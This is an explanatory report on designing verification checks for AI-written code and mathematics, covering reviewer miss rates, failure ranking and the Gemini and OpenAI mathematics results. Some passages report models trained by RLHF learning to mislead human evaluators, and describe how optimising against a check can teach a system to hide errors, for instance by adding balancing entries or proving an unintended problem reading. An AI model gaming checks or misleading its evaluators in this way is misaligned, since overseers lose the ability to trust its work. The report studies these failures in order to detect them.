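# Designing Verification Tests for a System's Likeliest Failures

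## Reviewing an output and verifying it

Verifying a piece of work means checking it by a procedure whose result depends on whether the work is correct, not on how it reads. A programmer verifies a program by running it on inputs whose right answers she already knows. A mathematician can have a computer check a proof step by step, and a bookkeeper adds up both columns and compares the totals. Review is more common, and means that a competent person reads the work and judges whether it seems right. Scientific journals decide what to publish largely by review, and many software companies have one programmer read another's changes before they go live.

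Large language models now write much of the code, analysis and mathematics that people have to accept or reject. They write fluently whether or not they are right, so reading their work is not a reliable way to check it. No single procedure exposes every kind of error, so anyone verifying this work has to decide which errors are most likely, build a procedure that gives a different result when one of them is present, have it run by a person or system that wouldn't make the same mistake, and find out how often it misses them.

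In this report, the *system* is whatever produced the work, whether an AI model, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps), an ordinary program or a person. Its *output* is the work itself, such as an answer, a program, a proof or a report. The other terms are easier to learn from an example.

### A program that loses invoices

Suppose a small firm asks an AI model for a program that sorts its invoices by date, and the model returns this:

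```python
def sort_invoices(invoices):
    return sorted(set(invoices), key=lambda inv: inv.date)
```

The function can lose invoices, even though its name fits, the code is short, and the list comes out in date order. `set` keeps only one copy of anything that occurs twice. If a café ordered the same crate of milk twice in one day, and the firm's records hold only customer, date and amount, Python treats the two invoices as equal and `set` drops one without an error message.

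A reviewer may well pass this program. They might not notice `set`, or might assume it is there for tidiness. Looking at the sorted list doesn't help much, because one missing invoice among four hundred is hard to spot.

Dropping duplicates is a *failure mode*, a specific way an output can be wrong. A *check* is a procedure with a pass condition fixed in advance. A simple check for this failure runs the program on a list that contains a repeated invoice and passes the program only if every invoice occurs as many times in the output as in the input, so the faulty program can't pass. A check's *oracle* is the information that specifies the right result, or a condition any right result must satisfy. Here the oracle is the input list and the fact that sorting only rearranges items, so the check doesn't need a second, trusted sorting program.

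A check can easily miss this fault. The faulty program passes if the test list has no duplicates, if the check compares only which invoices occur and not how often, or if it tests only date order, which the program gets right. Comparing the total amount before and after would catch the missing milk invoice. *Automation and Validation*, a blog post from December 2025, recommends consistency checks like this, such as whether a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. It says they are often easy to write, but that passing them is necessary and not sufficient for correctness. For example, a program that overwrote one invoice with another for the same amount would still pass the comparison of totals.

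Whether dropping duplicates is wrong depends on the *specification*, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to achieve. If the firm had asked for a list cleaned of accidental double entries, the same line of code might have been correct. A reviewer who has only the code can't tell. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with five functions, each containing one bug that was wrong only under an industry convention. One function split an insurance premium over a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual days. Another made aircraft maintenance due when both the hour limit and the cycle limit had passed, instead of either one. Four AI models reviewed the functions, and detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how visible the convention was from the code. Five functions are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate why an oracle often has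 to come from outside the output.

### What a pass is worth

Two numbers describe how good a check is: its *miss rate*, the share of outputs with a given failure that it passes, and its *false alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Both apply equally to a reviewer if "seems right to me" counts as a pass.

Neither number is quite what the firm wants to know, which is how likely it is that the failure is still there once the program has passed. That also depends on how common the failure was to begin with. Write *p* for the chance of the failure before anyone looks, *m* for the miss rate and *a* for the false alarm rate. A share *p*·*m* of all outputs are faulty and pass anyway. A share (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) are correct and pass. So, among the outputs that pass, the faulty share is

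P(failure | pass) = *p*·*m* / (*p*·*m* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to one failure mode, with every output that lacks the failure treated as correct.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, 200 drop duplicates (*p* = 0.2), and there are no false alarms (*a* = 0). A review that misses 70% of the faulty programs passes 140 of them along with the 800 good ones, so about 15% of the passed programs (140 out of 940) still lose invoices. A targeted check that misses 5% passes only 10 faulty programs with the 800 good ones, or about 1%. The review lowers the chance that a program the firm uses is faulty from 20% to 15%, which is a small improvement for an afternoon's work.

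The formula is easier to reason with as odds (the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure). A pass multiplies the odds of failure by *m*/(1 − *a*). If a reviewer passes 70% of faulty work and 70% of sound work, that factor is 1, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged, however carefully the reviewer read.

Otherwise, false alarms barely change the result. With *a* at 10%, the 15% becomes 16% and the 1.2% becomes 1.4%. The bigger problem is that the firm sends back a tenth of its sound programs. The starting probability matters much more. If only one program in a hundred dropped duplicates, even the poor review would leave a risk of 0.7%, and a special check might not be worth writing.

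All of this requires a rough estimate of *m*. The usual method is to plant errors and count how many get past the reviewer. Researchers have tested human reviewers this way for decades.

### What reviewers catch

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomised 607 reviewers of the BMJ, a general medical journal, to a face-to-face course, a self-taught training package or no training. Over the study period, the researchers sent each reviewer the same three test papers, into each of which they had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors. Not everyone reviewed all three, and *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on peer review and predatory publishing, gives between 418 and 522 reviewers per paper. Reviewers reported on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training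 had little effect.

That is a miss rate of 67% to 71% per error, so the 70% in the invoice arithmetic is close to the rate for medical reviewers. Earlier experiments had similar results. Reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine missed two thirds of the ten major errors in a doctored manuscript, and in another trial reviewers found on average two of the eight weaknesses that experimenters had added to an accepted paper.

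The error the BMJ reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning the trial had not really assigned patients to treatments by chance. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers pointed it out. Among those who didn't reject, fewer than 40% did so on any of the three papers, although this flaw can invalidate a trial's results.

These numbers probably understate the reviewers' ability somewhat. They count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who finds that the randomisation is biased may recommend rejection and stop looking. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of flawed papers than of errors, since finding three major errors out of nine is ample grounds for rejecting a manuscript. When a program has only one fault, however, the reviewer has to find that particular fault to know that the program is flawed.

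*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well people review AI-written work. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error when it isn't. Researchers have proposed that programmers review short AI-written assertions instead of long AI-written programs, which works only if programmers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each reviewed ten items drawn from 26 functions, and each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion. The participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

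These results give a miss rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of 26% for the formula. If an assertion has a 20% chance of being wrong, a programmer's approval lowers that chance to about 15%. In the experiment, where half the assertions were wrong, roughly 41% of those that participants approved would have been wrong. The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models, but the experiment tested how well people judged the assertions.

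An example from Kaufman and Murali has more or less the invoice bug, this time in the check. A function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The AI-written assertion reads perfectly well, but it compares only numbers with different *values*, when it should compare numbers at different *positions*, so it ignores duplicates. Given the list 5, 5, a correct function returns true and the assertion rejects the answer. The assertion also tests nothing when the function returns false.

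People without programming experience did no better in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), which surveyed marketing and sales professionals about AI-written analyses of sales data. The ten participants in the first survey saw plain-language accounts of eight analyses. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, the three best performers would earn a bonus worth 75% of the base pay, and everyone had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. Participants still did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that were serious enough to cause a bad decision.

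Participants were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. Most overlooked that an analysis of sales peaks ignored seasonality, though marketing people know that holidays affect sales. An omission is hard to see because, as with the lost invoice, there is nothing on the page to look at. Layout helped in one case, where the AI had to optimise a price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed this in the original prose, and eight of nine noticed it when a second survey set the method out in separate steps. When the steps came with suggested alternatives, only four of nine noticed. These groups are too small to rely on the exact numbers.

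AI reviewers can even identify a defect and still accept the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on reviewing patches (proposed changes to a program) that looked plausible but were wrong. The Haiku model, at its high-effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it named the defect. Perhaps the model had judged that the task didn't require the behaviour, but the researchers did not classify the reasons. A check prevents this because someone decides what counts as a pass before the patch arrives.

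It is harder to say how well readers judge mathematical proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs, human judges labelled each proof correct or incorrect, with a written justification, and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. That figure measures how sure the judges were, which is weak evidence of how often they were right, given Kaufman and Murali's result. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) is more encouraging. It went through the assessments of ten results that OpenAI had published and identified no surviving confirmed substantive error in the principal ones. Besides reading, it counts formal checking by computer, reconstruction by people, reuse by other researchers and public correction as cumulative support. It also warns that people have not independently reconstructed every informal proof, and that a computer-checked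 proof of a related statement does not necessarily settle the published claim.

### Why fluent work is harder to review

Few readers check every line of a long piece of work with equal suspicion. Most rely on cues, such as whether the notation is sensible and whether the author dwells on the difficult step or on a trivial one. These cues are useful as long as people who write well also tend to be right, as used to be the case among mathematicians. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal."

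Reputation is another cue that can stop being useful. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that produces a hundred research papers a day. All of them come from the same source, so reputation gives a reader no reason to trust one more than another, and checking a paper at the frontier of research may not be substantially easier than writing it.

Training can make a language model's errors harder for reviewers to catch. Developers commonly refine these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after RLHF, the share of outputs that human evaluators misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on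 programming. The evaluators also approved substantially more wrong outputs than before. The models had become more persuasive without becoming better at the task. These were 2024 models, and the effect was far smaller when the researchers trained against a better reward, so other fluent systems may not show it to the same degree. Still, reviewers have reason to doubt human approval as a measure of correctness when it was also the training target.

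In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that reviewers can approve an AI-written change while mistakenly believing they understand it. A programmer who has to change unfamiliar code by hand must understand it first, or the change won't work. Reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed the automated tests doesn't force that understanding. Spinellis connects this with the illusion of explanatory depth, the finding that people think they understand mechanisms such as sewing machines far better than they do, and with automation bias, the tendency to check less when a machine has made a recommendation. The psychology is well established, but its application to code review is his extrapolation, if a reasonable one.

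Kaufman and Murali's experiment, which also varied the AI-written comment accompanying each assertion, offers some support. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Poor comments lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25.

Labelling code as AI-generated may make reviewers spend longer on it without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer where it was complex. The length of their eye jumps, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't record who found them, so it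 is unknown whether the extra time helped participants find more.

Help from a second AI has a mixed record. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* said that AI-generated summaries of the proofs made them faster and better at finding errors, though this is their own impression. In a controlled experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that reviewers who started from an automated review adopted 89% of the issues it listed, but concentrated on the places it had flagged and risked overlooking problems in the rest of the code. The automated reviews saved no time and did little to help reviewers detect severe problems.

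### Readers who know what to look for

The reviewers discussed so far mostly had a general instruction to find what is wrong. In the 1990s, a series of software inspection experiments tested whether a narrower instruction works better. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) studied 48 graduate students in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

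Teams of three inspected requirements documents, which state what software must do. One document described a water-level monitor for a steam plant and contained 42 known faults, and the other described a car's cruise control and contained 26. The faults had arisen naturally when the documents were written or adapted. Team members read alone for up to two hours and then met to pool their findings. Some teams read ad hoc, with only a general classification of faults. Others used a checklist with questions such as whether all interfaces were clearly defined. In the remaining teams, each reader followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

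The professional teams found these shares of the known faults, each figure being the average of two teams:

| Reading method | Water-level monitor | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% |

Across the two looser methods, professionals found 21% of the faults, compared with 38% using scenarios. For students, the figures were 35% and 51%. Using a checklist, the industry's standard practice, worked no better than reviewing without one. Meetings also brought no net gain, since professional teams first noticed 5.0% of the faults there but failed to report 6.7% that a member had already found alone.

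The result is striking because readers using the scenarios found more faults than those using the checklist, even though the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. The exact percentages won't carry over to other work, because there were only six professional teams, the documents were shorter than industrial ones, and most of their content was in a formal notation that industry seldom used. But the comparison between methods came out the same way for students and professionals.

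Research on medical journals has found something similar. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study of 119 researchers who had never reviewed a report of a clinical trial. They used an online tool built around specific points on which such reports are often incomplete, and correctly classified 6.39 of nine points per manuscript, against 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. The comparison slightly overstates the tool's benefit, since ordinary reviewers have other things to attend to. Less specific help has less effect. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors, and that emails reminding them to consult a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the published reports are.

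Reading with a scenario is still review because it relies on the reader's judgment. Like verification, it involves deciding which failure to look for, and that alone nearly doubled the professionals' detection rate. Readers still missed 62% of the faults, so it makes sense to write a check wherever the failure allows one.

### What only a reader can do

People can only write a check for a failure they have thought of, and reading the output is one of the main ways they come to think of one. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem. During peer review, a referee found a serious flaw that nobody had known to test for, and Wiles spent another year repairing it.

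How much a reader notices depends on which materials they open. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews, some written by AI models, of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert said of an AI-written criticism that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code to find the problem, and that if the criticism was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Another expert thought the AI reviewer of a different paper was correct, but hadn't gone through all of the code and couldn't be certain. A criticism like that is a good candidate for checking by running the code.

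Review also serves purposes that have little to do with finding errors. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about 15% of the changes resulting from code review were functional. The rest concerned structure, documentation and other things that make code easier to maintain. Programmers also review one another's work to share knowledge and keep a sense of shared ownership of the code. There may be no way to write a pass condition in advance for whether an explanation is clear, a report answers its reader's question, or a proof is elegant. For such judgements, a competent reader's opinion is the best evidence available.

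The invoice program needs both review and verification. A reader who questions why the code uses `set` has found the failure mode, and the firm can then run the count comparison on every later version without relying on a reader to notice the problem again.

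## Finding the likeliest failures

A workable way to find the likeliest failures is to split the output into separate claims, list how each could be false, estimate how often each failure occurs, and rank the failures by how often they would get past the checks already done. A common failure that those checks nearly always catch is less urgent than a rarer one that they always miss.

### Claims and their failures

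An output usually involves more claims than its text states. The invoice program is useful only if it lists invoices in date order, includes each one as many times as the records do, can handle an invoice without a date, and leaves the original records unchanged. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

Date order, for instance, depends on how the firm stores its dates. If they are text with the day first, Python compares them character by character and puts 02/12/2026 (2 December) ahead of 03/01/2026 (3 January). It helps to describe a failure this specifically, because a tester can work out what to test from "the program sorts dates as text" but not from "the dates might be wrong".

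Some claims also depend on others. If the firm prepares its tax return from the sorted list, a lost invoice makes the return wrong too, and the estimate of harm should include that error.

One source of failure frequencies is an error audit, in which someone checks a batch of finished work and counts the errors. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist. The rate in 2023 was one in 2,828, so anyone still using that figure would underestimate the frequency by a factor of about ten.

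Incident logs record the failures that caused trouble for users but omit those that users never noticed, which could easily include a missing invoice. Graded samples, in which experts mark a set of outputs right or wrong, are more reliable but expensive. Scientific American reported that the organisers of First Proof, a test of AI models on research mathematics, paid expert graders for one round. The grading, which one organiser called "kind of a painful, thankless task," involved two days of intensive review at Harvard.

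When there is no data, the list of likely failures can start with errors the system is known to make. Language models sometimes invent references or cite a real theorem in a stronger form than was proved, so both failures belong on the list for an AI-written proof.

These estimates will often be rough. If an audit of 20 outputs finds one with a given failure, the true rate could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 25%. But they only need to be precise enough to rank one risk above another.

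### Ranking by remaining risk

With *p* again as the chance of a failure before any checks, *m* as the miss rate of the existing checks, and *h* as the harm if the failure reaches a user,

remaining risk = *p* × *m* × *h*

The earlier formula for the chance of a failure after a pass divides *p*·*m* by the share of all outputs that pass. This share is the same for every failure on the list because they all concern the same kind of output and the same checks. Ranking by *p*·*m* therefore gives the same order as ranking by the chance of each failure after a pass. Multiplying by *h* then gives more weight to the more serious failures.

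Suppose the firm already compares the total amount before and after sorting, and that this catches 90% of the programs that lose invoices. It has no check for dates sorted as text. With invented numbers, and harm in hundreds of dollars, the ranking looks like this:

| Failure | *p* | *m* | *h* | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses invoices | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Sorts dates as text | 0.04 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.20 |

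Losing invoices is two and a half times as common as sorting dates as text, but the date failure carries four times the remaining risk, with an expected loss of $20 per program the model writes, compared with $5 for lost invoices. The firm should therefore write the date check first. Even if it had overestimated the date risk by a factor of four, the two risks would be equal.

The new check changes the order again. If it catches 80% of the date failures, their remaining risk falls to 0.04, and losing invoices returns to the top of the list. An equally good second check for lost invoices would have removed only 0.04 of risk, compared with 0.16 for the date check. If one check takes far more work than another, it makes sense to compare the risk each would remove per hour.

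With several checks, *m* must be the share that gets past all of them. Two checks that each miss 10% of the lost invoices may together miss more than 1%, since they may miss the same ones.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have ranked failures in a similar way since the late 1940s, when the US military wrote a procedure for it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a design part by part and lists how each part could fail, why, and what would happen. Aerospace companies and carmakers adopted the method. In its common form, the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection rating of 10 means that existing controls would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then deals with the highest-scoring failures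 first.

These three ratings correspond to *h*, *p* and *m*, but they are ordinal, so a higher rating means more without specifying how much more. This becomes a problem when a team multiplies them. Suppose the team gives an occurrence rating of 8 to failures that affect one part in 50, and 4 to failures that affect one in 10,000. Multiplying the ratings treats the first kind as twice as frequent, when it is 200 times as frequent.

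This can reverse the ranking. For example, a cracked seal and a loose wire might both have a severity rating of 5. The seal has an occurrence rating of 8 and a detection rating of 4, for a score of 160. The wire has an occurrence rating of 4 and a detection rating of 9, for a score of 180, so the team starts with the wire. If these ratings mean that 2% of parts have a cracked seal and inspectors miss 10% of them, while 0.01% have a loose wire and inspectors miss 90% of them, then 0.2% of parts leave the factory with an undetected cracked seal and 0.009% with an undetected loose wire, which makes the seal about 22 times as large a risk.

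In 2019 the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority. This avoids multiplying the ratings, but someone still has to decide which priority each combination gets.

FMEA remains a good way to list the failures, because it makes a team consider every part and ask whether anything would detect its failure. For ranking them, even a crude probability is better than a rating, because an estimate like "about one in fifty" can be off by a factor of three and still be meaningful to multiply. Harm is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. If nobody can estimate its cost, the remaining-risk formula has the same defect as the risk priority number. It's then better to sort the failures into a few levels of harm and rank them by *p*·*m* within each level.

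### Gemini and the Erdős problems

AI-written mathematics is an unusually good source of data for ranking failures by likelihood, because experts have graded large batches of it and recorded why answers failed. A claim to have solved an open problem includes at least three claims: that the proof is valid, that it answers the question people were asking, and that nobody had answered it before.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tested all three. They work mostly at Google DeepMind and at universities, and they used Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. In December 2025 they gave it the 700 problems then marked "open" in an online database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia includes a verifier that reads its draft answers, and this passed 212 of them as potentially correct.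 Human mathematicians then graded the 212. They found 12 too ambiguous to classify, often because the question was open-ended, and sorted the other 200 as follows:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The agent produced good answers to 13 of the 700 problems it was given, or about 2%. For an answer that the verifier has passed, the relevant figures are those in the table, which already account for that check. Even among these answers, a flawed proof is by far the most likely failure.

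Suppose a formal proof check rejects all 137 flawed answers. Of the 63 that remain, 50 (79%) answer the wrong question. Misreading was a little over a third as common as a flawed proof, but it is now the failure to work on. Joseph Myers made much the same point in a Lean community discussion (2026) about Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in a formal language. He wrote that having AI models formalise their own work can help separate the 137 from the 63, but is less useful for deciding whether what they proved was interesting.

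The causes of the misreadings suggest what to check. Most came from ambiguous terms. The database's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations, so it often chose another legitimate meaning. Supplying the definitions takes little effort and might have prevented many of the 50. Others came from problem statements that had lost a condition somewhere between Erdős's notes and the website.

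Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. Aletheia solved it as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then helped establish that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, although he had stated it correctly in two others. Comparing the answer with the website or the 1995 paper would not have revealed the error.

The next claim to fail was that the solutions were new. For five of the 13 good answers, Aletheia had found a published solution. It had worked out the other eight itself, but the team later found four of those in the literature too. The count of apparently new solutions was once nine, and it fell as more people looked. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, lists five new and eight old, whereas the revised paper by Feng and colleagues lists four and nine. They say that searching the literature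 and working out whether each answer addressed the intended problem were the longest and hardest part of the project, and that formal verification can't help with either.

This failure can come to light late, as it did with Problem 397. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, wrote the proof in Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem then turned out to be from the 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. Experts made a related complaint to Scientific American about a later OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages, saying that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

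The 68.5% figure is an estimate. Most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant field, and the team asked them to work fast, which made their grading less accurate. When five mathematicians graded one answer to problem 1051, four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because it described an important step as "standard", and they still disagreed after discussing it. Models have also improved a great deal since December 2025, and newer ones presumably produce a smaller share of flawed proofs. Unless they have improved as much at interpreting the questions, misreading will now account for a larger share of failures.

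### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

About 42% of the main results came with formal proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's own repository. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI had published about 50% without full verification. Formal proofs may be much rarer in some fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty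 manuscripts in his area and considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The release therefore needs two rankings of likely failures. For manuscripts without a formal proof, the first thing to suspect is a flawed argument. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland was most concerned about this group. He expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Where Lean has accepted a proof, a flawed argument is much less likely, and the main things to suspect are a formal statement that doesn't match the problem or a formal proof that differs from the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that researchers led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch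 in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, though Hansen doubts that it is fatal.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes three withdrawals caused by a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Formalizing the argument in Lean would have exposed the error, because Lean would have rejected the step. The article also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify hypotheses and dependencies, and fix an obsolete citation. A complete formal proof would force an author to address gaps in the argument and missing hypotheses, but it wouldn't catch the obsolete citation.

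People found errors in 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) in one day, so the true error rate is probably higher. The three withdrawals also represent a single mistake. And because OpenAI chose which results to publish, the figure isn't a good guide to how often the model would be wrong on a problem that somebody else gave it. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help in estimating that rate.

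The repository should become more useful over time. OpenAI plans to record each correction as a new version and keep the earlier versions public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). Anyone could then use the repository as an incident log, counting the kinds of error to re-estimate the ranking.

### Failures missing from the list

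One objection to this approach is that a list contains only the failures somebody thought of. Putting more effort into the top entries does nothing about a failure that isn't listed, and a high pass rate on the listed checks may make people less likely to look for other failures.

The Erdős project ran into this problem. Feng and colleagues write that they hadn't anticipated the difficulties of misread problems and of searching for earlier solutions. They discovered these difficulties because mathematicians read the surviving answers closely and sent them to outside experts. If the team had checked only whether the proofs were valid, it would have announced 63 solutions instead of 13.

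So it's sensible to reserve some effort for work that isn't based on the list. Part of it should go to audits, in which someone thoroughly examines a random sample of outputs, including ones that passed every check. The sample should be random because a sample of suspicious-looking outputs mostly contains the failures people already suspect. The rest of the effort can go to open-ended review, the kind of reading that exposed the flaw in Wiles's first proof.

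The audit also helps to decide how much effort to reserve for kinds of error not yet seen. A method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next error will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of errors found. If an audit turns up 40 errors and six of them are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 15%. If every kind has occurred several times, the list is probably close to complete for that system and that type of work. The estimate assumes that future outputs resemble the audited ones and that the auditors can recognise an unfamiliar error.

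### Errors that move when the system changes

Outputs can stop resembling the audited ones, particularly if developers train the system to pass the checks. In the invoice example, 10% of the programs originally lose invoices, and the comparison of totals misses a tenth of those, so 1% of all programs lose invoices and still pass.

Suppose the developers now train the model on that comparison until the model stops writing programs that fail it. The failure rate drops from 10% to 1%, but the comparison misses all the remaining failures, so *m* rises from 0.10 to 1 and the remaining risk is still 0.05. Anyone who updated *p* but kept the old value of *m* would calculate 0.005, which is ten times too low, and would see no failures in the test results.

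Optimizing against a check can also create new failures. A model trained to produce matching totals might learn to add a balancing entry whenever the program loses an invoice. The RLHF experiments described earlier found something like this with human approval as the check. Submitting repeated attempts until one passes can have a similar effect without any training.

In mathematics, this pressure would probably favour misreading the problem. Feng and colleagues found that an unintended reading often made a problem trivial. A system rewarded for any proof that Lean accepts can therefore earn the reward more easily by proving the wrong reading, unless something else checks that the statement matches the intended problem.

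The list needs re-estimating after every change that could affect it: a new version of the model, new instructions or tools, a different kind of task, or a new check used in training. Both *p* and *m* need fresh estimates, though people are more likely to forget *m*. The new audit should look at outputs that passed the checks, because the checks can't reveal errors that the system learned to hide from them during training.

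## Turning a failure into a check

The most urgent failure on the invoice firm's list was sorting dates as text. This happens inside the program, so a check has to use something a tester can see from outside, such as the order of two particular invoices. A program with this failure would put the earlier example's invoice from 2 December 2026 before the one from 3 January 2026, while a program without it would put the January invoice first.

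Both predictions are worth writing down, because correct and faulty programs sort many test lists the same way. Python puts 01/03/2026 before 02/03/2026 even when it compares them as text, so a test with those two dates passes both programs. A tester who considers only what a correct program should do can easily pick such a list.

Next, the check needs an oracle, a source for the correct answer that is independent of the program. Here it is the calendar, in which January comes before December. The check passes if the output contains both invoices and lists the January one first. The tester should set this condition before running anything, since it is tempting to explain away an odd result. If December came first, someone might decide that the program was meant to list the newest invoices at the top.

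Finally, the tester runs the check on a program she has deliberately broken by making it sort dates as text. If that program passes, the check is faulty. Perhaps the test converts the dates into Python's date format before the program receives them, so the failure can't occur.

A check also has to pass correct work, or a check that rejected everything would count as a success. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents write tests, credits an agent with finding a bug only if its test fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. The benchmark has 100 problems with planted bugs, drawn from 40 Python libraries, and the best agent found 83% of the bugs.

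### How much a pass is worth

The ratio

P(pass | correct) / P(pass | failure present)

measures how well a check discriminates. It is the inverse of the earlier factor *m*/(1 − *a*), so a pass divides the odds of failure by it.

Suppose the tester draws pairs of dates at random from a single year instead of choosing them. Sorting as text gets a random pair wrong about 44% of the time, because the two dates must fall in different months and the later one must have the lower day number. The check therefore misses the fault 56% of the time with one pair, but only about 0.3% of the time with ten pairs. If 4% of programs have the fault to begin with, as in the firm's ranking, and there are no false alarms, the results are:

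| Test | P(pass \| fault) | Ratio | Chance of fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dates from one month | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| One random pair | 0.56 | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| Ten random pairs | 0.003 | 350 | 0.01% |

The thousand dates provide no evidence about this fault, despite looking like the most thorough test, because they all fall within one month, where text order and date order agree. The pair chosen by hand is a better test than all three, because a program that sorts dates as text always puts that pair in the wrong order.

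A failed check is evidence that the failure is present, and its strength depends on a different ratio, P(fail | failure present) / P(fail | correct). If a check rejects 95% of faulty programs and 20% of correct ones, a pass is fairly strong evidence of correctness, with a ratio of 16. But if only 4% of programs are faulty, about one in six rejected programs would be faulty.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a similar idea called severe testing, a term she takes from Karl Popper. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and probably would not have passed the test so well if it were false. The thousand dates from one month meet only the first requirement.

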